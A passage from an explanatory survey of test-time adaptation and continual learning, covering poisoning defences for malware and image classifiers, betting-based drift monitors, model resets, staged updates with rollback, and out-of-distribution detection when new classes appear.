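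Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, obtained much better results with a filter. Their attacker knows roughly which features the detector uses and alters malware to resemble harmless files. When the altered files were labelled "harmless" in the training data, the share of malware the retrained detector recognised fell from 94.7% to 86.0% in the worst case. Performance remained stable when the files were labelled correctly.

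Even the 86.0% somewhat overstates the damage. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on only 0.9% of harmless files, down from 3.2%, and it ranked files almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 99.2% both before and after retraining. Retraining had mainly moved the detector's threshold, so a defender who noticed this could probably have recovered much of the loss by moving it back.

The filter used three models that judged files by different features, and it accepted a file only if all three agreed. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. The model that examined a file's structure caught 94.2% of them by itself, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. But the filter also kept only 84.5% of clean data. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, and if 15.5% of those needed manual checks, that would mean about 87,000 checks a day.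 The files with the lightest changes did the most damage. The paper describes such changes as easy to detect but gives a figure only for the heaviest. The study is preliminary and includes a single round of poisoning.

### Which harmful inputs a detector can stop

The two malware studies differ in how visible the poisons were to the filters, and a simple inequality shows why that matters. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs and $Q$ that of harmful ones, both described by the features that the detector measures. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assign to the same set of inputs. A detector that rejects a share $a$ of the ordinary inputs can then reject at most

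$$a + d$$

of the harmful ones. If $d$ is 10%, a detector that may reject 5% of ordinary inputs catches no more than 15% of the harmful ones, however cleverly it computes its score.

For a broken camera, $d$ is close to 100%. It can also be high when an attacker doesn't know what the detector measures, as with the structural model of Dolejš and colleagues. An OOD detector can therefore stop most noise, many clearly foreign objects and some careless attackers. If it scores inputs by confidence, it can also stop many of the poisons that make the model unsure, which do the most harm to a method like Tent.

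If an attacker matches the features that the detector measures, $d$ is small and the detector is nearly useless. The ablation by Su and colleagues suggests that such poisons are also the ones to worry about. A wrong label on an ordinary file is even harder to detect, because the input itself is ordinary and $d$ can be zero. Only a check of the label can reveal the problem. Malicious pictures that look like snow are a borderline case, since a detector strict enough to reject them would also reject real snow.

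None of the four groups that attacked test-time adaptation tested UniEnt, or a similar method with a separate detector, in its main experiments. Such a detector may do better than an entropy threshold, particularly if the attacker doesn't know about it. But the defences that worked best in Su and colleagues' tests limited how much the model could learn from any input the filter had accepted, rather than trying to recognise poisons.

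## Deciding when to adapt and how to undo it

An attacker whose inputs look ordinary can get past any filter that checks inputs one by one. But a system can also monitor the whole stream and learn only once the stream has changed. Or it can allow some wrong updates and limit how much damage they do and for how long.

### Betting that something has changed

Suppose the operator of the road-sign classifier records the entropy of its predictions on a few thousand ordinary images. For each new image, let $u$ be the share of recorded values that lie below the new one. As long as nothing changes, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Now imagine a gambler who bets play money that something has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake $\epsilon$ between −2 and 2 before each image. The image then multiplies the wealth by

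$$b(u) = 1 + \epsilon\,(u - 0.5).$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, the most uncertain prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and the most confident halves it. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 for any stake $\epsilon$. Statisticians call such a wealth process a test martingale.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich. If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. To see why, suppose many gamblers play and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth is still 1, and the share $p$ who reach 20 contribute at least $20p$ to that average, so $20p \le 1$. The limit holds however long the game lasts, whereas an operator who repeats an ordinary 5% test every day will eventually get a false alarm.

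If each odd input multiplies the wealth by 1.5, the wealth is 17.1 after seven odd inputs and 25.6 after eight, so the alarm comes at the eighth. With a stake of 2, the alarm would come at the fifth, but a single prediction with $u = 0$ would reduce the wealth to zero.

The 5% limit assumes that earlier inputs don't help predict the next value of $u$. Video frames and bursts of anomalies both violate this assumption, video frames because consecutive ones show the same sign. With the earlier continuation probability of 0.9, 48% of bursts last at least eight readings, which is long enough to raise the alarm.

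### Adapting as far as the evidence goes

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, let the bet control how much the model learns. For each image, their method, POEM, does the following:

1. It computes the entropy of the prediction and its rank $u$ among the recorded values.
2. It sets a target for the entropy, namely the recorded value with rank $u - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,u(1-u)$.
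3. It adjusts the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers to bring the entropy closer to the target, unless the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. It changes the stake in the direction that would have won more on this image.

With a stake of $\epsilon = 1$, an image at rank 0.80 gets a target at rank 0.72. If the model has become too confident, the stake turns negative, and with $\epsilon = -1$ an image at rank 0.20 gets a target at rank 0.28. Tent would lower the entropy in both cases. The shift in rank is proportional to the stake, so adaptation nearly stops once the entropies look normal again and the stake falls close to zero. POEM also gathers evidence from 100 images before its first update.

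On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, a vision transformer reached 67.4% accuracy with POEM, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 51.7% without adaptation. With a ResNet-50, POEM's lead over EATA was only 0.3 points. On ordinary ImageNet images, all methods roughly matched the original model's accuracy, but POEM changed the model's parameters least.

The test detects even harmless changes. When Bar and colleagues applied the mildest level of a brightness corruption, the gambler's wealth reached about $10^{200}$ without adaptation but levelled off with it. They also warn that a change in how often each class appears can trigger needless adaptation. An hour of speed limit signs on a motorway could do this if the classifier is unusually sure about speed limits. Unknown objects can raise the entropy too, and POEM would then train the model to be more confident about them. Poisons whose entropies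 follow the usual distribution would not affect the bet.

### Testing for harm instead of change

An operator usually cares more about errors than about entropy. *WATCH*, a monitoring method by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), bets on the size of a model's errors, so it needs the true answer after each prediction. Their example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young patients arrive, the inputs change, but an alarm would be a nuisance because the model has seen many young patients and predicts their risk well.

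WATCH therefore runs two bets. One looks only at the inputs. When it finds a change, WATCH trains a small classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and uses its output to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. The other bet then compares the new errors with the reweighted old errors. There are three informative outcomes:

| Change in the inputs | Errors larger than expected after reweighting | Diagnosis |
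|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild shift, such as younger patients |
| Yes | Yes | Shift too large to correct, such as much older patients |
| No | Yes | Changed relation between inputs and answers, such as a new microbe |

The adaptation here concerns the error margins that WATCH attaches to predictions. The model itself stays fixed until somebody retrains it.

On medical spending data with a harmless shift, an ordinary betting test raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before, while WATCH raised none. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH needed 116 observations on average to detect it, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. A method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which estimates the error rate directly, needed 537. On two other datasets, WATCH needed 190 and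 173 observations, and the 2021 method needed 603 and 803. Ordinary betting tests were as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting reduces needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection. The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out an assumption that the general theorem needs, that a new observation may depend on which earlier observations occurred but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have corrected this and report that it does not affect their experiments.

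The road-sign classifier receives no true answers. For such models, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, derive a lower bound on the error rate from the model's own uncertainty. Their monitor flags every image on which the highest class probability is too low. Some flagged images are correct and some unflagged ones are wrong, so

$$\text{error} = \text{flagged} - \text{flagged but correct} + \text{unflagged but wrong}.$$

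Only the share of flagged images is observable in use. But on labelled images from before deployment, the monitor can also measure the share that it flags although the model is right. If that share has not grown by more than the share of errors it now fails to flag, the current error rate is at least

$$\text{flagged now} - \text{flagged but correct before}.$$

For example, if the monitor flags 30% of new images, and 8% of the original images were flagged even though their predictions were correct, at least 22% of the new predictions are wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance, such as five percentage points. Adaptation changes the model's confidence, so the monitor also resets its flagging threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled original images.

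With false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor detected severe noise on ImageNet-C in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on clean images or on satellite photographs from later years, where the error rate rose but remained tolerable. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues gave Tent a learning rate so high that the model soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

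The assumption about flagged images held in nearly all of these tests, but nobody can check it after deployment without labels. Confident mistakes make the bound too low, so an F-24 board that the model confidently misclassifies as an old sign does not help trigger an alarm. The monitor also failed for methods that adapt only the last layer, until it measured uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class prototype.

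The test can also be slow to detect a change in a long deployment, because it uses the average error since the start. Suppose the error rate is 10% for $T$ steps and then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of five points, the average crosses 15% only after another $T/3$ steps. If the jump comes after a year, detecting it takes four more months. Restarting the monitor every week would avoid this delay, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

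A valid test shows that the stream has changed or that errors have become more common, but whether the model should learn the change depends on its cause. Heavy snow and a permanently broken camera can both set off an alarm, but only the snow is worth learning from. Labels don't always reveal the cause, since a monitor like WATCH can't always distinguish a batch of falsified labels from a changed relation between inputs and answers.

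### How small mistakes add up

A model that learns from its own predictions can fail even without anomalies. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, demonstrate this with a classifier that separates two bell curves centred on 0 and 2. It keeps a centre for each class and moves it towards the average of the points assigned to that class. At each step, they changed 10% of its correct predictions of the upper class to the lower one. The lower centre drifted upwards until the classifier assigned every point to the lower class. Without these changes, the classifier stayed accurate. Once a model stops predicting a class, it gets no more examples from which to relearn it, so only a return to earlier parameters helps.

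CoTTA, which withstood poisoning well in the tests described earlier, combines two safeguards against such a collapse. One is an averaged model. A student with parameters $\theta'_t$ learns from each batch, and a teacher with parameters $\theta_t$ follows slowly:

$$\theta_t = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta'_t.$$

The teacher supplies the labels from which the student learns. With $\alpha = 0.001$, one bad update to the student moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way toward the student. When the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered versions of that image, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026).

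The other safeguard is random restoration. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which keeps resetting a small, random share of the weights to their original values to preserve what the model learned in training. At the usual rate of 0.1% per step, half of the weights have been reset at least once after 693 steps. But each reset weight is then updated again using a model in which most weights still reflect the old mistakes.

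### Starting again from the original model

Most tests of test-time adaptation are too short to reveal a slow collapse. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, therefore built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, as fog might turn to rain. They chose the mixtures so that an unadapted ResNet-50 found the whole stream about equally hard. Their own method, RDumb, uses EATA's rule for selecting and weighting images, drops its penalty for moving away from the original weights, and restores the original model every 1,000 steps. The table compares average accuracy on their stream of medium difficulty with that on an older stream a tenth as long:

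| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Fresh statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

EATA without its penalty still filters samples by entropy. It did well on the short stream, but its accuracy on the long one was only 1.1%, even though the stream contained only known classes. Filtering by confidence therefore didn't prevent the collapse, while resetting the same method raised its accuracy to 38.9%. EATA's penalty worked nearly as well as resetting here, but with a vision transformer EATA reached only 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

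Resets do little harm in these tests because the model learns quickly. It reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps of 64 images each, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The interval between resets hardly mattered. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps, and fell to 42.1% only at 125. Press and colleagues also checked whether the size of the weights could warn of a collapse, but the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

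Resetting the model every 1,000 steps removes the effect of a wrong update after at most 64,000 images. But an attacker who keeps sending poisons can start again after each reset. Resets also remove what the model has rightly learned, so a car with a new camera would have to learn the brighter pictures again each time. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset, and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) also criticize scheduled resets, because they don't depend on how close the model is to collapse. Their method decides during use when to reset and which parts of the model to reset, then tries to recover useful knowledge that the reset removed. They report that it helps most under difficult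 conditions. Bar and colleagues suggest using their betting test to trigger resets, but have not tried this.

### Braking before the collapse

Hoang and colleagues avoid full resets. Their method, PeTTA, uses an averaged teacher and tracks how far the average features of each class have moved from their original position. If $D_y$ is the squared distance for class $y$, measured relative to the original spread of the features, then

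$$\gamma_y = 1 - e^{-D_y}.$$

Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average over the classes predicted in the current batch. PeTTA multiplies the teacher's normal learning rate by $1-\bar\gamma$ and the strength of a pull towards the original weights by $\bar\gamma$. When $D = 0.1$ for every class, the teacher learns at 90% of its normal rate. This falls to 37% at $D = 1$ and 5% at $D = 3$. An anchor loss also keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

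They tested PeTTA on streams that pass through the same corruptions twenty times, much as a security camera goes through the same changes of light every day. A few classes dominated each batch, which makes adaptation harder. These are the error rates on the first and the last pass:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first and last pass | ImageNet-C, first and last pass |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5%, 43.5% | 82.0%, 82.0% |
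| EATA | 81.6%, 89.4% | 60.4%, 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6%, 70.3% | 68.3%, 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3%, 18.0% | 63.6%, 99.9% |
| ROID | 72.7%, 72.7% | 62.7%, 62.5% |
| RDumb | 31.1%, 32.4% | 72.2%, 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3%, 23.0% | 65.3%, 60.2% |

A short trial can be misleading because a method may collapse later, as TRIBE did. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE still beat the unadapted model on the tenth pass, with an error of 79.8%, but two passes later its error was 96.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, it was better than PeTTA for all twenty passes and collapsed only when Hoang and colleagues extended the test to forty.

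Much of PeTTA's stability comes from the anchor loss. On ImageNet-C, the average error was 93.4% without any of the safeguards, 68.1% with the anchor loss alone, and 60.5% with the complete method. The variable brake mattered more on CIFAR-100-C, where the corresponding errors were 63.0%, 56.5% and 35.1%. PeTTA also beat RDumb on a stream of 5.1 million images of the kind that Press and colleagues designed, with an accuracy of about 36% against 25%. However, RDumb's creators reported a much higher accuracy for it, 38.9%, on a stream where the unadapted model scored 17%, as it did in the PeTTA comparison. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that PeTTA cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

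CoTTA, RDumb and PeTTA all return to the original model or stay near it, so they depend on that model remaining suitable. After a lasting change it may no longer be, so an operator needs a way to approve a newer version to return to instead.

### A staged update

Suppose the operator of a fleet of cars wants to update the shared road-sign classifier once a week. Instead of letting the live model learn from every batch, the operator can pass the data and the new model through five stages:

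| Stage | What happens | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | New images wait, with a record of their source | Passing bursts, broken cameras, floods of data from one sender | Patient attackers, permanent faults that nobody reports |
| Candidate update | A copy learns while the live model stays fixed | Immediate damage to other users' predictions, collapse during training | Wrong lessons that leave training looking normal |
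| Held-out check | Both models classify trusted, labelled images | General loss of accuracy, forgotten classes | Errors on images unlike the trusted ones |
| Partial release | One car in a hundred uses the candidate | Failures under current road conditions | Rare or targeted errors |
| Rollback | The operator restores the last approved version | Damage that appears after release | Harm already done |

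Quarantining images allows time to gather evidence that a single frame lacks. It also allows comparison between cars. If every car in a region sends pale images on the same morning, snow is a likely explanation, whereas a scratched lens affects only one car. Limiting how many images each car can contribute prevents one sender from dominating the update, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

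The held-out check measures harm directly, as Nelson's spam defence did, but for the whole update at once. It can therefore miss targeted damage. The poisoned malware detectors of Yang, Wang and colleagues lost at most 0.15 points overall, which would be one or two additional errors on 1,000 trusted images. Checking each class separately helps. If accuracy on one of fifty equally common signs falls by ten points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, but with 200 trusted images per sign, the operator would see about twenty additional errors on that sign. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a particular failure that affects more than 1% of some kind of image, the operator needs to test about 300 images of that kind with no failures.

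Small losses can also pass the check every week and add up. If the rule allows each candidate to be half a point worse than its predecessor, accuracy can fall by ten points in twenty releases, as in the boiling frog attack. The operator should therefore also compare each candidate with an older approved version. An attacker can also get a harmful candidate through by trying repeatedly. If the check misses 5% of harmful candidates and an attacker causes one every week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 93%.

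Partial release limits the harm of such misses, since a bad candidate in 1% of the cars causes about 1% of the errors it would cause in all of them. The trial could also use a risk monitor like the one in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which triggers an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate in use exceeds the highest plausible original error rate by more than a set tolerance. People would have to label a random sample of images from the trial cars, including ones the model was confident about.

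To roll back an update, the operator has to restore everything it changed, including the weights, normalisation statistics and detector thresholds. The operator also has to remove the harmful images from the store, or the next candidate model will learn from them again. A record of which images went into each version lets the operator remove only the harmful ones and retrain from the last good version without losing later, legitimate data.

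An update can also be made sooner if it is easy to undo. In the earlier example with bursts of anomalies, if partial release and rollback cut the harm of a false update by 90%, the best waiting time falls from 45 readings to 23.

A weekly cycle is still too slow for a snowstorm. Between releases, the cars could make quick, temporary corrections to their models and regularly reset them to the latest approved version. This would be similar to RDumb, except that RDumb resets to the original model.

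### When the trusted images grow old

The trusted images come from some particular time, and a changing world leaves them behind. A set from 2025 contains no F-24 boards, so a candidate can misread all of them and pass. The opposite mistake is just as likely. Suppose a candidate has adapted to the fleet's new camera, and its accuracy on new pictures rises from 80% to 92%, while its accuracy on pictures from the old camera falls from 95% to 93%. A check that uses only old pictures rejects it. If a share $s$ of the trusted pictures comes from the new camera, the measured accuracy changes by

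$$12s - 2(1-s)$$

points, so the candidate passes only if $s$ exceeds one seventh. In the same way, a grocer who tested a forecast on sales from 2019 would have rejected any model that had learned from March 2020.

The monitors' reference data also become outdated. POEM compares new entropies with those of original images, and Schirmer and colleagues' monitor sets its thresholds using labelled original images. After a lasting change, these monitors may keep raising alarms about a model that works well.

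If the operator replaces a random tenth of the trusted set each month with pictures from the new camera, their share reaches 19% after two months, enough for the candidate to pass. But each replacement gives an attacker a chance to influence the standard by which the operator judges updates. The new images should therefore come from a random sample of the stream that no single user can control, and be labelled by people who don't see the model's predictions. The operator also shouldn't choose which old images to drop by age alone. Pictures from a camera that no car uses any more can go, but last winter's snow scenes should stay because cars will encounter snow again.

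## Updating the detector and adding new classes

A filter that rejects F-24 boards keeps them from damaging the road-sign classifier, but the classifier can't recognize them until it has a class for them. Similarly, a detector will flag every picture from a new camera until it is updated to treat those pictures as normal.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world continual learning*, describe the complete process as a loop. For the F-24 board, it would go like this:

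1. The detector flags the board as unlike any known sign.
2. The system characterises it by finding what it most resembles. The board looks like a no-entry sign, so the car can treat it as one for now, while weighing the risk of being wrong.
3. The system obtains labelled examples, from people or by interacting with its surroundings.
4. The classifier learns the new class, and the detector must accept it as known from then on.

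The last step can make the classifier worse at recognizing the old signs. Training on new signs changes parameters that the classifier uses to recognize the old ones, and the old training images may no longer be available to correct this. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. It matters here because the old signs stay in use alongside the new ones.

### Which batch, and which class within it

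In class-incremental learning, a model learns its classes in batches, called tasks, and must then recognise all of them without being told which task an input belongs to. Suppose the fifty old signs form task 1 and a few new signs form task 2. Kim and colleagues split the prediction into two factors:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid \text{task } k, x)\; P(\text{task } k \mid x).$$

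Suppose a classifier assigns an F-24 sign a 60% probability of being one of the new signs and, given that it is new, a 95% probability of being an F-24. The F-24 class then gets a probability of 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of 0.51 for the task (the batch the sign belongs to) and 0.05 for the class within the task, so nearly all the loss comes from uncertainty about the task.

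Finding the right task is a form of OOD detection. Give each task its own detector, which should accept that task's inputs and reject all others, and let $q_k$ be the probability it assigns to an input belonging to task $k$. Dividing each $q_k$ by their sum gives the task probabilities. To allow for signs that belong to no task, Kim and colleagues add a further option, "none", with weight $\prod_k (1-q_k)$:

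$$P(\text{task } k \mid x) = \frac{q_k}{\sum_i q_i + \prod_i (1-q_i)}.$$

If the old-sign detector outputs 0.3 and the new-sign detector outputs 0.8, the probabilities are 24% for old signs, 65% for new signs and 11% for "none". If both detectors output 0.1, the probability of "none" is 80%. Without the "none" option, the probabilities of old and new for the same input would be 50% each.

They prove that good prediction within tasks and good detection together guarantee good class-incremental learning, and that both are necessary. The necessity follows from the product above, because a class can never be more probable than its task. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to the right sign, it must assign at least 90% to the right task and at most 10% to all the other tasks together. Its task probabilities can therefore serve as the detectors' outputs, with each detector assigning at least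 90% probability to the correct answer.

In ordinary class-incremental learning, however, this requirement covers only detection among tasks the model has already learned. A classifier may separate the old signs from the new ones perfectly and still be unable to tell that a third kind is neither. The requirement extends to unlearned classes only when the classifier must also recognise inputs that belong to no learned class.

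Kim and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. They started with two methods that prevent forgetting: HAT, which blocks changes to neurons important to earlier tasks, and SupSup, which picks a separate subnetwork for each task. They replaced the ordinary training of each task with CSI, a detection method that trains the network to tell images apart from rotated copies of themselves.

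| Method | AUROC between tasks | Accuracy when told the task | Accuracy over all 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 77.7% | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 84.5% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 79.2% | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 86.8% | 93.0% | 65.1% |

CSI improved both the accuracy within tasks and the choice of task, so better detection explains only part of the gain. But if the final accuracy had risen only in proportion to the accuracy within tasks, it would have reached about 45% for HAT and 47% for SupSup, so most of the improvement must have come from choosing the right task.

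A high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate classification, though. A-GEM, an older method, had about the same AUROC as plain HAT but classified only 9.3% of the images correctly. One possible reason is that AUROC measures each task's scores separately, while the classifier has to compare scores across tasks, and those scores may be on different scales. When Kim and colleagues used a few stored images from earlier tasks to bring the scores onto a similar scale, the average accuracy of HAT combined with CSI over five experiments rose from 59.7% to 62.1%.

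### Detection as tasks accumulate

In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how well class-incremental models detect objects that belong to none of the learned classes. They combined four such models with 15 detectors and tested them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with six collections of unknown images. Detection got worse with more learning steps, which the researchers attribute to two biases. The model becomes less confident about old classes, so their images start to look unknown. It also tends to assign unknown objects to known classes with too much confidence, especially the most recently learned ones.

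If this happened to the road-sign classifier, then after learning the 2026 signs it would flag some ordinary older signs as strange and mistake the next new sign for one from 2026.

Miao and colleagues' remedy, BER, trains an additional classifier on top of the frozen network. This classifier is used only for detection, so it can't reduce the main classifier's accuracy. It learns to treat blends of images from two different new classes as unknown. It also learns to treat blends of stored old images with new ones as examples of the old classes, which should restore confidence in those classes. They avoid using old images to imitate unknown ones because the few stored examples are typical of their classes. Blends of them would fall close to the middle of a class, and training the classifier to reject those blends would shrink the region it accepts.

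In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (December 2025), Gupta, Balia and colleagues object that this benchmark covers few continual-learning methods and uses as many unknown images as known ones, more than a deployed system would normally meet. Their own survey and benchmark covers more than 450 combinations. They divided CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and, after each task, tested whether detectors could recognise images from classes the model had not yet learned. This is harder than spotting images from a different dataset, and closer to the case of the new road sign.

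The table shows results with maximum probability as the score. The first row is for a model that retrains on all earlier data at every step.

| Method | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks | Final accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data kept | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 70.4% |
| ER-ACE | 68.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% | 39.5% |
| Replay | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 33.7% |
| BiC | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% | 41.5% |
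| LwF | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% | 20.3% |
| iCaRL | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% | 36.7% |
| DynamicER | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 38.5% |

The first row hardly changes, so dividing the classes into more tasks does not by itself make detection harder. The decline in the other rows comes from learning without full access to the old data. Replay, which mixes up to 2,000 stored images into later training, kept most of its detection ability. DynamicER, which adds new parts to the network for each task, had higher final accuracy than Replay, but its detection was close to chance.

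Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for good detection. Their data support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", since LwF was about half as accurate as DynamicER but detected unlearned classes slightly better.

Simple scores such as entropy, energy and the largest logit were the most reliable. Detectors that measure the distance to stored feature averages mostly did worse, because every update changes the features but not the stored averages of earlier classes. HAT's protected neurons would avoid this problem, and Gupta and colleagues point to earlier work in which distance-based detectors did well when combined with HAT.

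Training the model to make low-confidence predictions on a separate set of unrelated images had mixed effects. With ten tasks, it raised BiC's AUROC from 64.7% to 72.1% but lowered its average accuracy across all steps from 62.0% to 55.9%. iCaRL's AUROC fell by almost eight points, and its average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 24.9%. Blending fractal patterns into the training images improved both measures for every method in the table except ER-ACE.

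### When normality itself moves

Some detectors have no classes to add. Security systems often learn what normal network traffic or normal system logs look like and flag everything else. A new office routine and a new attack are then both just abnormal, and the detector needs somebody to tell them apart. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, developed OWAD to keep this work small. It compares recent records with older ones that analysts have already confirmed as normal:

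1. It replaces each raw score with its rank, the share of older normal records with a lower score. Raw scores may all lie between 0.9 and 1, and ranks spread them out. (POEM's betting test uses the same kind of rank.)
2. It tests whether the ranks of the recent records are distributed differently from those of the older ones. To do this, it shuffles the records between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. If this rarely happens, normality has probably shifted.
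3. It searches for a set of records that reproduces the new distribution using as many old records and as few new ones as possible. An analyst labels only the new ones in this set and removes any real anomalies.
4. It retrains the detector on the remaining records in the set, with a penalty on changing parameters that matter for the old ones.

Suppose 80% of the recent log entries follow old patterns and 20% come from a new backup service. The old records can represent the 80%, so the analyst mainly needs to review the backup entries.

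The penalty in the fourth step is

$$\lambda \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{new}} - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $\Omega_i$ measures how strongly parameter $i$ affects the detector's output on the older records. OWAD gives little weight to old records that no longer help describe the new distribution. The detector can therefore forget a routine that the company has abandoned while keeping the ones still in use.

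Han and colleagues tested this on logs from a supercomputer. Each method could use labels for at most 30% of the recent records and updated the detector once, at the first test date:

| Method | False alarms, first and third date | Missed anomalies, first and third date |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 and 6,585 | 135 and 39 |
| Retraining on old and new records | 2,238 and 6,213 | 233 and 28 |
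| OWAD | 1,491 and 2,519 | 120 and 35 |

OWAD greatly reduced false alarms but caught only a few more anomalies. It did better when it was updated early. Its F-score, which combines false alarms and misses, was about 0.65 on the third date after an update on the first date, but below 0.45 after an update on the second. Han and colleagues suggest that the shift had grown too large by the second date.

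Another test measured the smallest share of labels that was enough. For network intrusions it was 10%, or 5,000 traffic records once a year. For login records it was 5%. The supercomputer logs needed 30%, but so many entries were identical that an analyst would have to label fewer than a thousand for the first update.

OWAD was also tested for 18 weeks on devices that control part of China's power grid. On one device, weekly false alarms rose from 45 in the first week to 1,678 in the last, because the number of users and their file transfers had changed. On another, they rose from 68 to 3,103 after a system update changed the order in which services started. Updating the detectors in week 9 would have reduced the last week's false alarms to 154 and 98. For a third device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, which an operator labelled and explained in about half an hour.

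Nobody knew which real attacks, if any, had occurred on these devices, so the trial measured only false alarms. A detector can also reduce false alarms by becoming too lenient, and the power-grid figures can't rule this out.

OWAD uses labels collected after a shift. In *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023) instead try to prepare the model in advance for gradual shifts, such as from day to night. Their method, MOL, trains the model to adapt using series of unlabelled image sets that change step by step. At each step, MOL adjusts only the last parts of the network so that the features of the new images match those of the original ones. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features, samples artificial unknowns from the sparse outer region, and trains the classifier to separate them from the known images. After each series,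 it updates the rest of the network so that these small adjustments will work better next time. In use, only the last parts keep adapting.

Wu and colleagues report the best results among the methods they compared on 114 tasks. But in defining the problem, they assume that the images used for adaptation, though unlabelled, all belong to known classes, so someone must already have removed the images of the F-24 boards. They also assume that each change is small, which would not hold if the camera were replaced.

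### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

A deployed system collects plenty of images that nobody has sorted, and some detectors learn from this mixture directly. If $\pi$ is the share of unknown inputs, the distribution of the images collected in use is

$$P_{\text{use}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{known}} + \pi\,P_{\text{unknown}}.$$

One can then train a classifier merely to tell images collected in use from the original training images. The best possible score for this purpose is the ratio

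$$\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{known}}(x)} = 1 - \pi + \pi\,\frac{P_{\text{unknown}}(x)}{P_{\text{known}}(x)},$$

which rises and falls with the ratio of unknown to known. With $\pi = 10\%$, it is 0.9 for an image that only a known class could produce and 1.4 for one that is five times as likely under the unknown classes. So even though 90% of the images collected in use are ordinary, a classifier that treats them all as foreign can learn to rank unknown images correctly, given enough data.

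This works only if the known classes look the same in use as they did in training. After the first snowfall, snowy stop signs are far more common in the collected images than in the training set, and the classifier will learn to treat snow as evidence of an unknown object. The unlabelled mixture alone can't correct this, as Balachandran's two worlds illustrate.

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that methods of this kind need hundreds of unknown examples, which a system may take a long time to collect. But the examples are valuable because they show what goes wrong at one particular site. A detector for chest X-rays will meet many badly taken X-rays and hardly any pictures of the ocean. Their detector therefore starts with no assumption about what unknown images look like and labels the images it meets by itself.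 With few examples marked as unknown, it relies on a cautious score:

$$s(x) = \sigma_{\text{known}}(x) - \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{unknown}}(x).$$

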